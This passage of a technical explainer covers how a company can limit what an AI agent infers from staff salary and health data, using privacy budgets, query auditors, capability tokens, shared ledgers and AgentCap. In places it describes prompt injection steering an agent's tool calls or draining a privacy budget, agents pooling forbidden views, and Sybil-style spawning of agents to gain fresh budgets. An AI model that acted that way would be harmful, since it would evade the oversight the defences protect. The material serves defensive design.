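| Error in the diagnostic result | 20.3% | 7.8% |
| Attacker's error after 1 query | 10.2% | 11.9% |
| Attacker's error after 16 queries | 3.2% | 11.9% |

The first row overstates the benefit of reuse alone. RootGuard used the whole conversation's budget on the original measurements, with more for those that mattered most to the formula, so its noise was smaller from the start. The attack results are better evidence for reuse because both methods had the same total budget for the measurements in those tests. In 21,600 sessions with an agent built on GPT-5.4 nano, the errors in the diagnostic result were similar, at 22.2% and 7.6%. RootGuard's ε can't be compared with the values above because its definition protects less against telling apart values that are far apart.

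The company could use the same method for its totals. It would add noise once to the nine department totals and five age-band totals, count those 14 figures against the privacy budget, and let the agent calculate anything from them. But the figures go out of date as people join, leave or have birthdays, and every new set uses as much of the budget as the first.

### What noise does not protect

Some permissions are no longer useful if their answers are noisy. The mailroom needs the right name for each staff code, since a wrong one would misdirect parcels. A yes/no answer about one person has the same problem, because randomised response, the standard method, gives the true value only 73% of the time at an ε of 1. The health table is also exact, but HR wanted it for absence statistics, so noisy counts could replace it. If the agent keeps exact access to the health table and the lookup, adding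 noise to the payroll totals does not protect anyone's health flag.

Small groups are difficult even when an approximate answer would do, because the noise has to be large enough to hide one person's contribution, and in Legal one person is a sixth of the department. Lowering the salary cap to 70,000 would reduce the average noise by 30%, but the total would leave out 14,000 of Keller's salary and 1,000 of Brandt's.

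Free text is harder still, because someone first has to decide which words are sensitive. Anshumaan and colleagues assume that software has already identified the sensitive values perfectly, and they tested only numbers. When they adapted a privacy method designed for text to medical measurements, the average error was between 263% and 403%. *Private-RAG* avoids having to identify sensitive words by protecting whole documents, but a patient who appears in ten documents could have a total ε of 100. Counting the text an agent writes against the privacy budget is also a separate problem from counting what it reads.

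Differential privacy does not hide facts about a group, even if they reveal something about its members. Suppose 24 of the 30 flagged employees work in a warehouse with a staff of 28. Anyone who saw an accurate noisy count could conclude that a given warehouse worker probably has a condition. Removing that worker's record would barely change the count, so the conclusion doesn't depend on their data and isn't a breach under the definition, though the worker may still see it as one.

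The limits on belief assumed that the holder already knew all the other records, and they are weaker when records are related. If all six people in Legal receive the same confidential bonus, removing Keller's record leaves five copies of the figure. Six records that always change together can turn an ε of 1 into 6, which is enough to raise the holder's confidence from 50% to 99.8%. Lahjouji and Colaco point to two refinements of differential privacy, Pufferfish and Blowfish, that let an owner adapt the guarantee to what needs protection. To use them, the owner has to state which secrets matter or how the records are related, which ordinary differential privacy does not require.

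### When the budget runs out

A budget of 1 allows only ten answers at 0.1 each. The company could renew the budget every month, but most salaries don't change that often, so the guarantee would weaken from 1 to 12 over a year. If the company instead stopped answering permanently once the budget ran out, Finance would no longer get its payroll totals.

One way to make the budget last is to make each answer only as accurate as it needs to be. Lahjouji and Colaco describe methods in which the analyst specifies the accuracy and the system uses the least privacy budget that achieves it. An average error of 5% requires an ε of about 0.15 for the whole company's payroll and 4.9 for Legal's. An agent that can choose its own accuracy also controls how much of the budget it uses, so these methods still need a filter to enforce the cap.

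An agent can also use up the budget without learning anything useful. It might repeat a failed task in a loop, or an outsider might use prompt injection to make it ask ten pointless questions. With individual budgets, repeated questions about one subject exhaust only the relevant records. Wu and colleagues note that a user who keeps submitting the same query may get one good answer and then worse ones, because the relevant documents are no longer available. They suggest saving earlier answers and reusing them, which doesn't use any more of the budget.

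Reusing the earlier answer to a repeated question keeps exact repeats from using up the privacy budget, but an attacker can vary the questions. The company can reserve part of the budget for each team, so that many requests under the Facilities permission can't use up Finance's share. Each team then gets fewer or noisier answers, and other teams can't use what one team leaves unused unless someone reassigns it.

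## Refusing requests that would complete a disclosure

Adding noise to answers does not work for the mailroom, which needs exact names, or for anyone who needs Legal's exact payroll. The company can instead give exact answers and refuse any request that would complete a disclosure. It can check for this each time the agent makes a request, or once, when a team asks for a new permission.

### Checking each request against past answers

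In query auditing, a program called an auditor stores every answer a holder has received. Before the database answers a new request, the auditor tests whether the new answer and the stored ones would together determine a secret, and refuses the request if they would.

For payroll totals, the test is ordinary algebra. Suppose Keller, Brandt and Duarte work on a project with a fourth employee, Paul Weber, who earns 58,000. The agent may request the total salary of any group within this team. The auditor writes each request as a row, with a 1 for everyone in the group and a 0 for everyone else:

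| Request | Keller | Brandt | Duarte | Weber | Total salary | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 155,000 | Answer |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 117,000 | Answer |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 130,000 | Refuse |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 104,000 | Answer |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 142,000 | Answer |

The totals determine Keller's salary if some combination of their rows equals (1, 0, 0, 0). To check, the auditor rescales rows and subtracts multiples of them from one another until the first nonzero entry in each row is a 1 and every other row has a 0 in that column. If a simplified row has only one nonzero entry, the totals reveal that person's salary.

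Requests 1 and 2 simplify to (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0). Each row still involves two people, so the auditor answers both. Request 3 would reduce the rows to (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0), which would reveal three salaries. For example, 155,000 plus 130,000 minus 117,000 is twice Keller's salary. Request 4 leaves at least two people in every row. Request 5 adds no information, because the agent can already calculate its answer from requests 1, 2 and 4.

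The rank of a set of rows is the number that remain after removing any that follow from the others. Here the rank is three and there are four unknown salaries, so one more independent total would reveal all four. The auditor can now give totals for only five of the 15 possible groups, and the agent could work out all five itself. If Finance now asks for the total for Keller and Duarte, the auditor must refuse, though it could have answered earlier. An agent that makes pointless requests can therefore prevent other teams from getting answers, much as it can use up a privacy budget.

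This check is quick even for the whole company, since the simplified matrix has 240 columns and at most 239 rows. It also detects differencing over time. For example, after Duarte's thirtieth birthday, the auditor refuses the new total for staff in their twenties until someone else joins or leaves that group. A pay rise adds a column, because the new salary is a new unknown.

The auditor must also account for outside knowledge. *Secure Databases* models a user who may already know some of the values before asking anything. If an old job advertisement gives Weber's salary, the agent effectively has the row (0, 0, 0, 1), and the totals it has already received reveal everyone else's salary. The company can add such rows only for salaries it knows to be public.

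The rank check also misses close estimates. If a published pay scale puts Weber between 57,000 and 59,000, the answer to request 5 puts Keller between 83,000 and 85,000. An interval auditor calculates the lowest and highest salary each person could have, given all the answers, and refuses a request if answering it would make a range too narrow. *An Efficient Online Auditing Approach to Limit Private Data Disclosure* explains that earlier auditors of this type re-examined the whole history for every new query. Its method instead updates a compact record of the current ranges, which saves time and storage.

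### When a refusal reveals the secret

Let a, b and c be three employees' bonuses, in thousands. The agent has asked for the largest and learned that it is 10. It now asks for the larger of a and b. If the answer is 10, c could be anything up to 10. If the answer is lower, c must be 10.

An auditor that looks up the true answer before deciding will refuse only when the answer is below 10. The agent can work this out, so it learns from a refusal that c is 10. The refusal conceals only the larger of a and b.

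Counts of health flags have the same problem. Suppose the agent asks how many of Keller and Weber have a flag. An answer of 0 or 2 would reveal whether each of them has one, but an answer of 1 would not reveal which one has it. If the auditor refuses only when the answer is 0 or 2, a refusal shows that either both have a flag or neither does. Weber knows whether he has a flag, so if he reads the agent's output, he learns whether Keller has one.

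In 2005 Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Kobbi Nissim proposed simulatable auditing to prevent this. A simulatable auditor decides whether to answer a request using only that request, the past requests and their answers, all of which the agent already has. The agent could therefore predict every refusal, so it learns nothing new about the data from being refused. The rank check for sums already works this way, because it uses only the membership of each group. Privacy filters avoid the leak similarly, by using only ε values.

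For other kinds of request, the auditor considers every dataset that fits the past answers. It refuses if the new answer would expose a secret in any of them. In the bonus example, it always refuses to give the larger of a and b, because the answer could be below 10.

This means the auditor refuses some requests that it could have answered without exposing anyone's bonus. Here, that happens when the larger of a and b is 10, which is true two-thirds of the time if each of the three employees is equally likely to have the largest bonus and there are no ties.

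The auditor has to refuse much more when the data are health flags. If it has no earlier information, it has to refuse even a request for the number of flagged employees in the whole company, because that number could be zero, which would reveal all 240 flags. HR would then get no absence statistics. Kenthapadi and colleagues also proposed a probabilistic version, which allows a small risk that an answer will change the holder's beliefs too much. This version can release more, but the company has to specify which datasets are likely and how much change is too much.

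*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) describes an alternative to simulatable auditing. Its auditor handles a mixture of sum, maximum, minimum and deviation queries, and is also designed so that its refusals do not leak information.

### Limits on group size and overlap

A simpler rule limits the size of groups, how much they overlap and how many requests the agent can make. Size limits alone fail because trackers use large groups that share most of their members. Limiting overlap makes it harder to cancel people out by subtracting one group's result from another's.

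*Secure Databases* analyses totals for groups of exactly k people, where no two groups share more than r people and the questioner already knows ℓ salaries. To determine another salary, the questioner needs at least this many requests:

1 + (k − (ℓ + 1)) / r

The proof works by counting the people the questioner must cancel out. The first group contains k people, and at most ℓ + 1 of them can remain at the end, namely the target and up to ℓ people whose salaries the questioner already knows. Everyone else in the group must appear in at least one other request. Each of those requests can include at most r people from the first group, so cancelling k − (ℓ + 1) people takes at least (k − (ℓ + 1))/r more requests.

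With groups of 20 that share no more than two people, an agent that knows no salaries needs at least 11 requests, so the company could allow ten. If the agent already knows five salaries, the minimum falls to eight, and a limit of ten no longer guarantees protection. Actual attacks may need more requests than the minimum. For groups of three that share up to two people, the formula gives a minimum of two requests, but the best possible attack takes four.

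The paper also shows that a small enough table is safe however many requests the agent makes. Each new group can share only a few people with any earlier group, so an attack needs more people than a small table contains. For this company of 240, allowing only groups of exactly 22, with at most one person in common between any two, would guarantee that the agent couldn't work out any new salary. The guarantee would hold only if the agent knew at most four salaries in advance.

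These rules exclude many useful requests. The nine departments and five age bands form 45 combinations averaging more than five employees each, so a department total and an age-band total will often have more than one person in common. Legal has only six members, so its payroll would never be available under a minimum of 22.

The formula also applies only to totals and averages. Without an overlap limit, medians can reveal a salary even to someone who knows none beforehand. If all salaries differ, 35 requests, each for the median salary of 21 people, are enough.

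### Why yes/no facts are harder to audit

The rank check treats each unknown as a number that could take any value, so it can miss what counts reveal about health flags. Suppose the agent receives these three:

| Group | Number with a health flag |
|---|---|
| Keller and Brandt | 1 |
| Keller and Duarte | 1 |
| Brandt, Duarte and Weber | 1 |

If Keller had no flag, Brandt and Duarte would both need one, which would make the count for their group with Weber at least 2. Keller must therefore have a flag, Brandt and Duarte must not, and Weber must have the remaining flag. The agent then knows whether each of the four has a flag, but the rank check would allow all three counts because the rank is only three and no simplified row has a single nonzero entry.

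An exact auditor must check whether any flag has the same value in every list of zeros and ones that fits the counts. *Auditing Boolean attributes* (Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan, 2003) proved that this problem is coNP-complete. No known algorithm solves every case quickly, and finding one would show that P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

Jonsson and Krokhin (2008) point out in *Computational Complexity of Auditing Finite Attributes in Statistical Databases* that the problem is still coNP-complete when every answer has the same simple form, that exactly one of three people has the attribute. They also study a stricter audit, which checks whether the answers narrow a value to a few possibilities. That is closer to what the company needs for salaries, since knowing that Keller earns one of two amounts is nearly as harmful as knowing the exact amount.

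A hardness result concerns the worst cases, and many real cases are easier. The census team used a solver to examine a similar problem for millions of people, most of them in small blocks. The company could likewise use a solver to check the counts it has already released, and might often get an answer. But the solver may run out of time, so the company would need to decide in advance what to do if that happens.

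### Checking a permission before granting it

An auditor that checks each request as it arrives may interrupt the agent halfway through a task. The company can find some problems earlier by checking each new permission against the ones the agent already has. This check assumes that the agent will receive every answer its permissions allow, and tests whether those answers together would determine a secret.

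In November, this check would have caught the mailroom's request, because the agent already had the health table. The company could then have given the lookup to another agent or replaced the health table with statistics. The holder's record has to include permissions that have ended, because the agent may have kept the answers it got while using them.

Payroll permissions need more care because the agent can repeat its requests as the table changes. Each permission could provide just one fixed set of totals a year. It would then be much less likely that only one person had moved between one set and the next, though this could still happen in a small group.

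Gerome Miklau and Dan Suciu proposed a stricter standard in 2004. Under their definition of perfect secrecy, a set of views is secure only if seeing the answers never changes the probability of any value of the secret. If the rows of a table are independent of each other, a view fails this standard when there is any possible row whose presence could affect both the view and the secret.

Legal's payroll fails this test for Keller's salary, because her row affects both. The payroll for Sales passes. The health table fails for her flag even without the lookup, so the company would have rejected it in June. Views that each pass the test are also secure together, because none depends on a row that affects the secret. The company can therefore approve requests separately under this standard.

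The standard is too strict for most office work. If every salary and health flag is a secret, the company has to reject both payroll permissions and the health table. Miklau and Suciu also developed ways to measure partial disclosure, for data owners who can tolerate a small amount of it.

Perfect secrecy also depends on the assumption that rows are independent. Values within a row can be related too. If everyone in a pay grade earns the same amount, hiding the salary column doesn't protect salaries while the grade stays visible. *Don't Be a Tattle-Tale* studies leaks through such dependencies. It criticises earlier methods for protecting only against exact reconstruction, and instead requires full deniability, meaning that the answers reveal nothing about the sensitive data.

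### The Chinese Wall rule

A much simpler check is to record which datasets a holder has read and block it from reading any that conflict with them. David Brewer and Michael Nash formalised this in 1989 as the Chinese Wall policy, designed for consultants who advise competing companies. A consultant may start with any bank, but after reading its confidential files, they may not read a competitor's.

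The company could place the health table and the staff-code lookup in the same conflict class. An agent that had read either one could then never read the other. To enforce this, the company needs only a list of conflicts and a record of what each holder has read. The rule involves no equations, and its refusals reveal nothing about the table's contents because they depend only on what the holder has already read.

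The rule is coarse, however. It blocks the lookup for a parcel even if the agent would never connect the name to a health flag. If three views reveal a secret only when all are combined, putting them in one class limits a holder to one view, although any two would be safe. The rule also does not prevent differencing within a single permission, such as through repeated requests for age-band totals.

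Somebody has to identify the conflicts first, and a conflict class that omits the fair-pay table would miss the link between that table's rows and the health table's rows. The rule also has to cover the whole holder, because giving the two views to different agents does not protect the flags from a manager who reads both agents' outputs.

### Training a model to recognise revealing sequences

People usually ask agents for data in ordinary language, and the company may state its rules that way too. In *SAFENLIDB*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained language models to apply such rules while writing database queries. The model receives a description of the database's structure, the security rules, the earlier questions with their queries, and a new question. It either refuses or writes a query in SQL, the standard database language.

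One rule bars users from seeing students' names together with their learning-disability status. A user might get the names with one question and the status with another, or ask for everyone except the students with a learning disability and work out who is missing. Each question can look harmless on its own, so the model has to consider the whole conversation.

Liu and colleagues generated the training data with a language model because expert-written examples are scarce and expensive. They identified nine patterns of unsafe questioning, including the use of complements, gradual narrowing and inference from totals. The model wrote sequences of queries that followed these patterns, and made safe versions by changing a crucial query so that the attack no longer worked. It then wrote the reasoning behind each decision.

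They first trained two small models to reproduce this reasoning. The models then generated several responses to each example, and a second stage of training favoured those that got both the safety decision and the SQL right. The table gives the percentage of safety decisions that were correct on two benchmarks:

| Model | SecureSQL | ShieldSQL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before training | 54.9% | 52.4% |
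| Llama 3 8B, after training | 64.4% | 84.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before training | 52.2% | 69.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, after training | 63.1% | 81.9% |
| GPT-4o | 60.2% | 79.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.6% | 79.4% |

ShieldSQL contains 540 conversations that Liu and colleagues produced with the same method as their training data and then refined by hand. Llama's gain of 32 percentage points therefore partly reflects familiarity with the patterns in that data. On SecureSQL, which other researchers built, the gain was less than 10 points, and the trained model still got more than a third of the decisions wrong. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 date from 2024, so the comparison does not show whether the trained model would beat current models.

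The trained models were also more stable as conversations grew longer, whereas most methods became less accurate. Liu and colleagues also used a score that combines SQL accuracy with penalties for too much or too little caution. Training raised Llama's score on ShieldSQL from −43.9 to −13.8, but every system they scored remained below zero.

Better scores on these tests would not limit cumulative leakage, because accuracy is an average over the sequences in a benchmark, while an attacker chooses which sequences to try and needs only one to work. If a model misses one revealing sequence in ten, and the misses are independent, an attacker who tries 20 ways to obtain Keller's salary has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. The rank check blocks every set of totals that determines her salary by linear algebra, however many sequences the attacker tries.

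The model also bases its decisions only on the history it receives. If the company gives it one conversation at a time, it can't take account of totals the agent obtained last month. It doesn't see the table's contents either, so its refusals can't leak data as the refusal about bonuses did. But it can't detect that Keller is the only member of Legal over 60 unless that fact is in its input.

A trained model may still catch requests that an equation-based auditor can't interpret, such as a question that depends on common knowledge about an illness. The company could use both, with the model screening questions and the auditor checking the resulting queries. Only the auditor's decisions would carry a guarantee, and only for the kinds of query and the prior knowledge that the company has written into the auditor.

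## What capability-based access control limits

Auditors and privacy filters work only if every request reaches them before the database answers. Security engineers call a component in that position a reference monitor. It must determine which requests an agent may make and on whose behalf. Capabilities are one way to specify this, and several recent designs for agent permissions build on them.

### A token that names the object and carries the right

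Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described capabilities in 1966, when many users were beginning to share one computer. In their design, each running computation has a list of capabilities, or C-list. Each entry points to one object, such as a segment of memory, and specifies what the computation may do with it, for example read it but not change it. A program refers to an object by its position in the C-list, so it can't name an object that isn't on the list. The operating system maintains the list so that programs can't forge entries.

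A capability is an unforgeable token that names a resource and carries the right to perform certain operations on it. One program can pass rights to another that it controls. *Early Capability Architectures* lists the commands for this, including GRANT, which copies a capability into the other program's list with chosen rights, and UNGRANT, which deletes that copy.

Many systems use access lists instead. An access list belongs to the object, so the staff table would have a list of the accounts that may read it. In a grid with a row for each program and a column for each object, an access list is one column and a C-list is one row. In November, the reviewer of the mailroom's request needed the office agent's row, because it would have shown that the agent already had access to the health table. It would not have shown permissions that had ended, even if the agent still had the answers it got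 by using them.

### Serving several people without mixing their rights

Norman Hardy gave the classic example of a confused deputy in 1988. A compiler on a shared computer had permission to write to its own directory, where it recorded usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions.

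With capabilities, the user gives the compiler a token for the output file instead of the file's name, and the compiler uses that token to write. A user who can't write to the billing file has no write token for it to give the compiler.

The office agent is in the compiler's position when it uses a shared service account to look up health flags for a team leader. In a capability system, the program around the model would attach the team leader's own token to the query. That token doesn't cover the health table, so the database would reject the query.

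Capability-based access control works only if the surrounding program keeps each person's tokens separate. If the model can choose among all of them, a misleading instruction can still make it use HR's token on a team leader's behalf. Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that enforces this separation all the way from the user to the tool.

Capabilities also control only new requests. If the agent read the health table for HR in the morning, it may answer the team leader from memory in the afternoon without querying the database.

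### Narrowing a payroll permission to one department for one hour

Attenuation means deriving a weaker capability from a stronger one. *AIP* (2026), a proposal for agent identity tokens, states that only the server that issues an OAuth token can narrow its scope. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduces a token that any holder can narrow without contacting the issuer.

A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of conditions called caveats, and a signature. The signature comes from HMAC, a function that turns a key and a message into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key, and the code doesn't reveal the key.

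Suppose the office agent's payroll permission is a macaroon. At 14:00 on 3 November, the agent is about to ask a sub-agent to look up Legal's total. Only the database has the secret key K.

| Who adds it | Text added to the token | New signature |
|---|---|---|
| Database | Identifier 4471 | s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier) |
| Database | View is department payroll | s₁ = HMAC(s₀, this caveat) |
| Office agent | Department is Legal | s₂ = HMAC(s₁, this caveat) |
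| Office agent | Time is before 15:00 on 3 November | s₃ = HMAC(s₂, this caveat) |

A macaroon keeps only the latest of its signatures. The office agent received s₁ from the database, used it as the key to sign the department caveat, and used the result as the key to sign the time caveat, which produced s₃. The sub-agent gets the identifier, the three caveats and s₃. To remove the department caveat, it would need s₁, which it can't calculate from s₃.

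When the sub-agent asks for Legal's payroll, the database starts from K, recomputes the signatures and compares the last one with s₃. It then checks that the request meets every caveat. If the sub-agent adds a caveat that the department is Sales, no request can meet both department caveats, so the token becomes useless.

*Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) formally defines what such tokens must guarantee. Birgisson and colleagues report that López-Alt proved three constructions secure.

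Checking this macaroon requires K, which only the database holds because anyone who knew K could rewrite the caveats. The sub-agent can read the caveats but can't tell whether they are genuine. *CAPMAS* (2026), which proposes another delegation system for agents, describes an attack on agents that read unverified caveats to decide which ones to add. Biscuit tokens, which *Vouchsafe* (2026) compares with macaroons, use public-key signatures, so a service can check them offline without sharing a secret with the issuer.

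A macaroon can also have a third-party caveat, which requires proof from another service. For example, the agent could require confirmation from the ticket system that Finance's request is still open. The sub-agent would get a second, short-lived macaroon, called a discharge, from the ticket system and present both macaroons to the database.

### Taking a permission back

Birgisson and colleagues list four approaches to revocation. The issuer can make tokens expire quickly, demand recent proof that a token is still valid, or check a central record such as a list of revoked tokens. It can also split the authority so the holder must collect fresh pieces before using it.

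Short token lifetimes protect less against agents than against people, because agents send requests faster. Tallam cites a 2026 analysis by Parakhin, in which the number of requests an agent can make after it should have lost a permission grows with its request rate multiplied by the token's lifetime. At ten requests a second, an agent whose token has an hour left can make 36,000 more requests. If it must renew the token after every 50 requests, it can make at most 50 more, regardless of its speed.

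None of these methods removes what the agent has already learned. If the company revokes the health table permission in July, the agent may still have June's rows in its memory or a log, and the lookup it receives in November would link those rows to names.

### What attenuation guarantees about knowledge

An attenuated token permits a subset of the requests that the original token permits, so it can't reveal more than the original. The same applies to any number of tokens that descend from the original. If a thousand sub-agents have narrowed versions of the same payroll permission and pool their answers, they learn only what one agent with the original permission could have learned.

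This guarantee holds only if the database applies caveats to requests, not to rows. Suppose a token permits only a request for the company's total payroll, and someone adds caveats that the department is Legal and the age is 60 or over. If the database treats these caveats as filters on the rows, the narrowed token returns Keller's salary, which the original token would never reveal. Macaroon caveats are conditions on the request, so a correct implementation would reject the request.

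Attenuation doesn't limit what separate tokens reveal together. An agent with t₁ and t₂ can make every request in either R(t₁) or R(t₂), and its knowledge is the common refinement of the two views. Even if the tokens for the health table and the lookup both descend from one token that permits reading the entire staff table, the guarantee that they reveal no more than that token doesn't protect the flags, because that token already reveals all of them.

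Even the one-hour token for Legal could expose a new lawyer's salary through differencing. If the lawyer joins the payroll at 14:30, an agent can make one request before that time and one after, and both will meet all the caveats.

The confinement problem, which Butler Lampson described in 1973, arises at a later stage, when a program already has confidential data and must be kept from passing the data to anyone except its caller. Blocking files and messages isn't enough, because the program could encode data in the bill for its services or vary its use of the computer in a pattern that another program can observe.

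Capabilities can block the obvious ways for an agent to pass on data. An agent without a token for email or shared files can't write to either. But it still has to answer the people it works for, and an answer can contain a salary. Even a perfectly confined agent would know every flag if it had the health table and the lookup, because confinement limits how many people the information reaches, not what the agent can work out.

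### One ledger behind every token

*AIP* argues that macaroon caveats are too simple to express time limits or budgets. The criticism about time limits seems mistaken, because Birgisson and colleagues use them in several of their examples. The criticism about budgets is fairer. A holder can copy a token, and nothing written in the copies can track their combined use, so the database has to keep that count outside the tokens.

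A separate count for each token fails for the same reason as a separate budget for each permission. If Finance, Pensions and HR each obtain a token with its own counter and a privacy budget of 1, whoever holds all three tokens can use a total budget of 3. All tokens for the dataset must therefore refer to the same ledger.

The reference monitor would then handle each request in four steps:

1. Check the token's signature and caveats.
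2. Find the ledger for this dataset and holder, and calculate the charge for the answer.
3. Deduct the charge if the balance covers it, and otherwise refuse.
4. Let the database compute the answer.

The monitor has to check the remaining budget and subtract each request's use in one indivisible step. Otherwise, when only 0.1 is left, two copies of the agent could each send a request that uses 0.1, and both would be answered if the monitor checked both before subtracting either.

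*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses a ledger of this kind for actions such as sending email or changing files. Each permission to act has a budget, an expiry time and a code that identifies retries. Before an action can run, a gate must deduct the use from the ledger, which processes all deductions in a single order. In 400 test episodes, a coding agent completed 231 tasks safely, and none of the unauthorised actions the tests looked for got past the gate. The ledger counts actions rather than what answers reveal, so the company would need to change it to deduct privacy losses instead.

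Macaroons can enforce the use of a shared ledger. If the database gives the first token a third-party caveat that requires the ledger's approval, every narrowed version inherits the caveat, and no holder can remove it. The ledger would issue a discharge for each request, which must name that request and work only once. Otherwise, the agent could reuse the discharge until it expired.

The drawback is that every request requires a message to the ledger. *CAPMAS* argues against third-party caveats for this reason, because waiting for another service undermines the benefit of narrowing tokens offline. The delay matters less if there is only one database, since the agent has to contact it for the data anyway and the ledger can run beside it.

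It matters more if five offices have copies of the staff table and each checks tokens locally. The company could give each office a fifth of the budget so they could work without contacting one another. But an office that had used its share would have to refuse requests even if other offices had budget left.

The database also has to refuse requests when it can't reach the ledger. Otherwise, an outsider could disable the budget by overloading the ledger with traffic. Tallam describes a related failure in a production system, with no attacker involved. When the gateway failed to connect a user's session to the right workspace, it silently gave the user wider access. The engineers changed it to reject the request.

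### Which ledger to charge

The monitor can identify a token, but the budget applies to a holder. The company therefore needs rules that connect the two:

| Situation | Ledger to charge |
|---|---|
| The company runs ten copies of the agent | One ledger for all ten |
| The agent gives a sub-agent a narrowed token | The agent's ledger |
| The agent starts a new session | The same ledger, with its existing balance |
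| A newer model takes over the agent's memory | The same ledger, with its existing balance |
| The agent answers a manager who also uses other agents | The agent's ledger and the manager's |

Starting a new session can't restore the budget, because earlier answers may remain in the agent's memory or in logs, and people who read them may remember them. Deleting the agent's memory removes only some of those copies.

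The manager needs a separate ledger because one person can combine answers from several agents. If an agent can answer from memory, recording only the current request is not enough, because the agent may repeat something it learned while working for someone else. The safe choice is to add everything the agent has already used to the manager's ledger at their first conversation.

An agent could also set aside part of its budget for a sub-agent, such as 0.2 of its remaining 0.6. The ledger must record this split and reduce the agent's own balance to 0.4. If only the tokens recorded the split, the agent could assign the same 0.2 to ten sub-agents.

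None of these rules help if new identities are easy to create and each one comes with a fresh budget. An agent that registers ten others gains ten more budgets. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. If each of the 1,200 OpenAI agents that shared a message board had started with a budget of 1, the group could have used a total of 1,200.

A new agent should therefore draw on the ledger of whoever registered it instead of having its own budget. Many companies could not do this yet. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace an agent's actions to a human sponsor in all their systems. They also describe unregistered shadow agents that run on borrowed credentials. The company could refuse requests that it can't trace to anyone or put them all on one common ledger, though one badly written script could then use up the budget for all the others.

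### AgentCap

Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, apply capabilities to individual tool calls. When the model proposes a call, it also declares an intent, such as paying a bill. A policy engine outside the model decides whether to issue a signed token for that call, and a gateway checks the token before it forwards the call to the tool. The token has 13 fields:

| Purpose | Fields |
|---|---|
| Identity | Token identifier, agent, session |
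| Permission | Action, resource, declared intent |
| Limits | Time of issue, expiry time, number of calls |
| Conditions | Permissions that the agent must already have, groups of permissions that it may not combine |
| Records | The agent's trust score at the time of issue, reference to the audit log |

In the banking policy, the token for sending money expires after 30 seconds and allows one call. The agent must already have permission to check the balance. The recipient must come from a trusted source, such as the user's instruction, and not only from a document the agent has read. An attacker who plants a payment request in a document therefore can't choose where the money goes.

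Every agent also has a trust score, which starts at 0.8 and drops by 30% after each anomaly, such as a denied request. Three anomalies in a row lower the score to 0.27, and AgentCap then revokes all the agent's tokens and isolates it.

Suresh and Gao tested two models on two prompt-injection benchmarks, AgentDojo (949 attacked tasks) and InjecAgent (1,054). They wrote the policies from descriptions of the tools and tasks, and did not change the policies once the tests began.

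| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Tasks completed under attack without AgentCap | With AgentCap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 73.6% | 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 75.7% | 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 74.1% | 62.2% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 73.0% | 65.4% |

This is good evidence that AgentCap defends against outsiders who try to trigger unauthorised actions, although each figure comes from a single run. When there was no attack, AgentCap reduced task completion by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points. Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o only needed the agent to write something in its reply. AgentCap checks tool calls, so it could not block those attacks, and it would not block a salary disclosed in a chat message either.

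The budget in an AgentCap token limits the number of calls but not how much information each call returns. One call to the health table returns 240 flags, while one call asking whether Keller earns more than 70,000 returns one bit. A limit of one call would therefore stop an agent from searching for her salary, which takes 16 such calls, but would still let it read the entire health table.

A limit on calls limits leakage only if the database also caps how much each answer can reveal. For example, ten calls for payroll totals, each with an ε of 0.1, would have a total ε of at most 1. Calls made with different tokens would then have to count toward one shared limit instead of a separate limit for each token.

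AgentCap's delegation rules compare each sub-agent's token with the token it came from. The action and resource must stay the same, the number of calls and the expiry time may not increase, and the number of further delegations allowed must fall. None of these rules limits the total number of calls across several sub-agents. An agent with ten calls could give ten to each of three sub-agents, unless the software also deducts those calls from the agent's own allowance.

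The exclusion rules come closest to what the health table and the lookup need. The policy engine denies a token if it would form a forbidden combination with tokens the agent already has in the same session. In a controlled test, it blocked both forbidden combinations. An analysis tool also checks the whole policy in advance. In a customer-service policy, it found that six of the 28 possible pairs were forbidden and that the rules had accidentally made one permission impossible to obtain.

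These exclusions are narrower than the Chinese Wall rule, which depends on everything the holder has ever read. An agent could read the health table in one session, save the rows, and use the lookup in another. Suresh and Gao list persistent memory as future work, but only for tracking where data came from. AgentCap also converts a rule about three or more groups into rules about pairs. When a secret takes three views to reveal, these pairwise rules are as coarse as a Chinese Wall conflict class.

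Agents can also get around the exclusions by sending each other messages. AgentCap lets an agent share information with another agent without sharing the right to make requests. That protects the tools from a sub-agent with too much authority. But if the sub-agent with the health table sends its rows to the one with the lookup, the second can use both without either agent needing a forbidden combination of tokens.

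### The requirement that no reviewed system meets

Surapani and colleagues set out seven requirements for agent authorisation and rated how well ten families of mechanisms meet each one. Their fourth requirement is a limit on what an agent can infer by combining results, which they believe should depend on the scope of the task rather than on each tool separately. Existing mechanisms meet this requirement least well. Token systems can keep a record of who delegated what, and information-flow controls can track data between tools, but none of the ten families enforces a limit on cumulative use for a task.

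They consider this gap different in kind from the others because closing it would take a new form of reasoning about sequences of requests, not an improvement to an existing mechanism. Their ratings cover only the sources they reviewed, and they point out that a mechanism that closes the gap may exist elsewhere. Tallam also requires enforceable rules about which resources an agent may combine, and considers the general problem unsolved.

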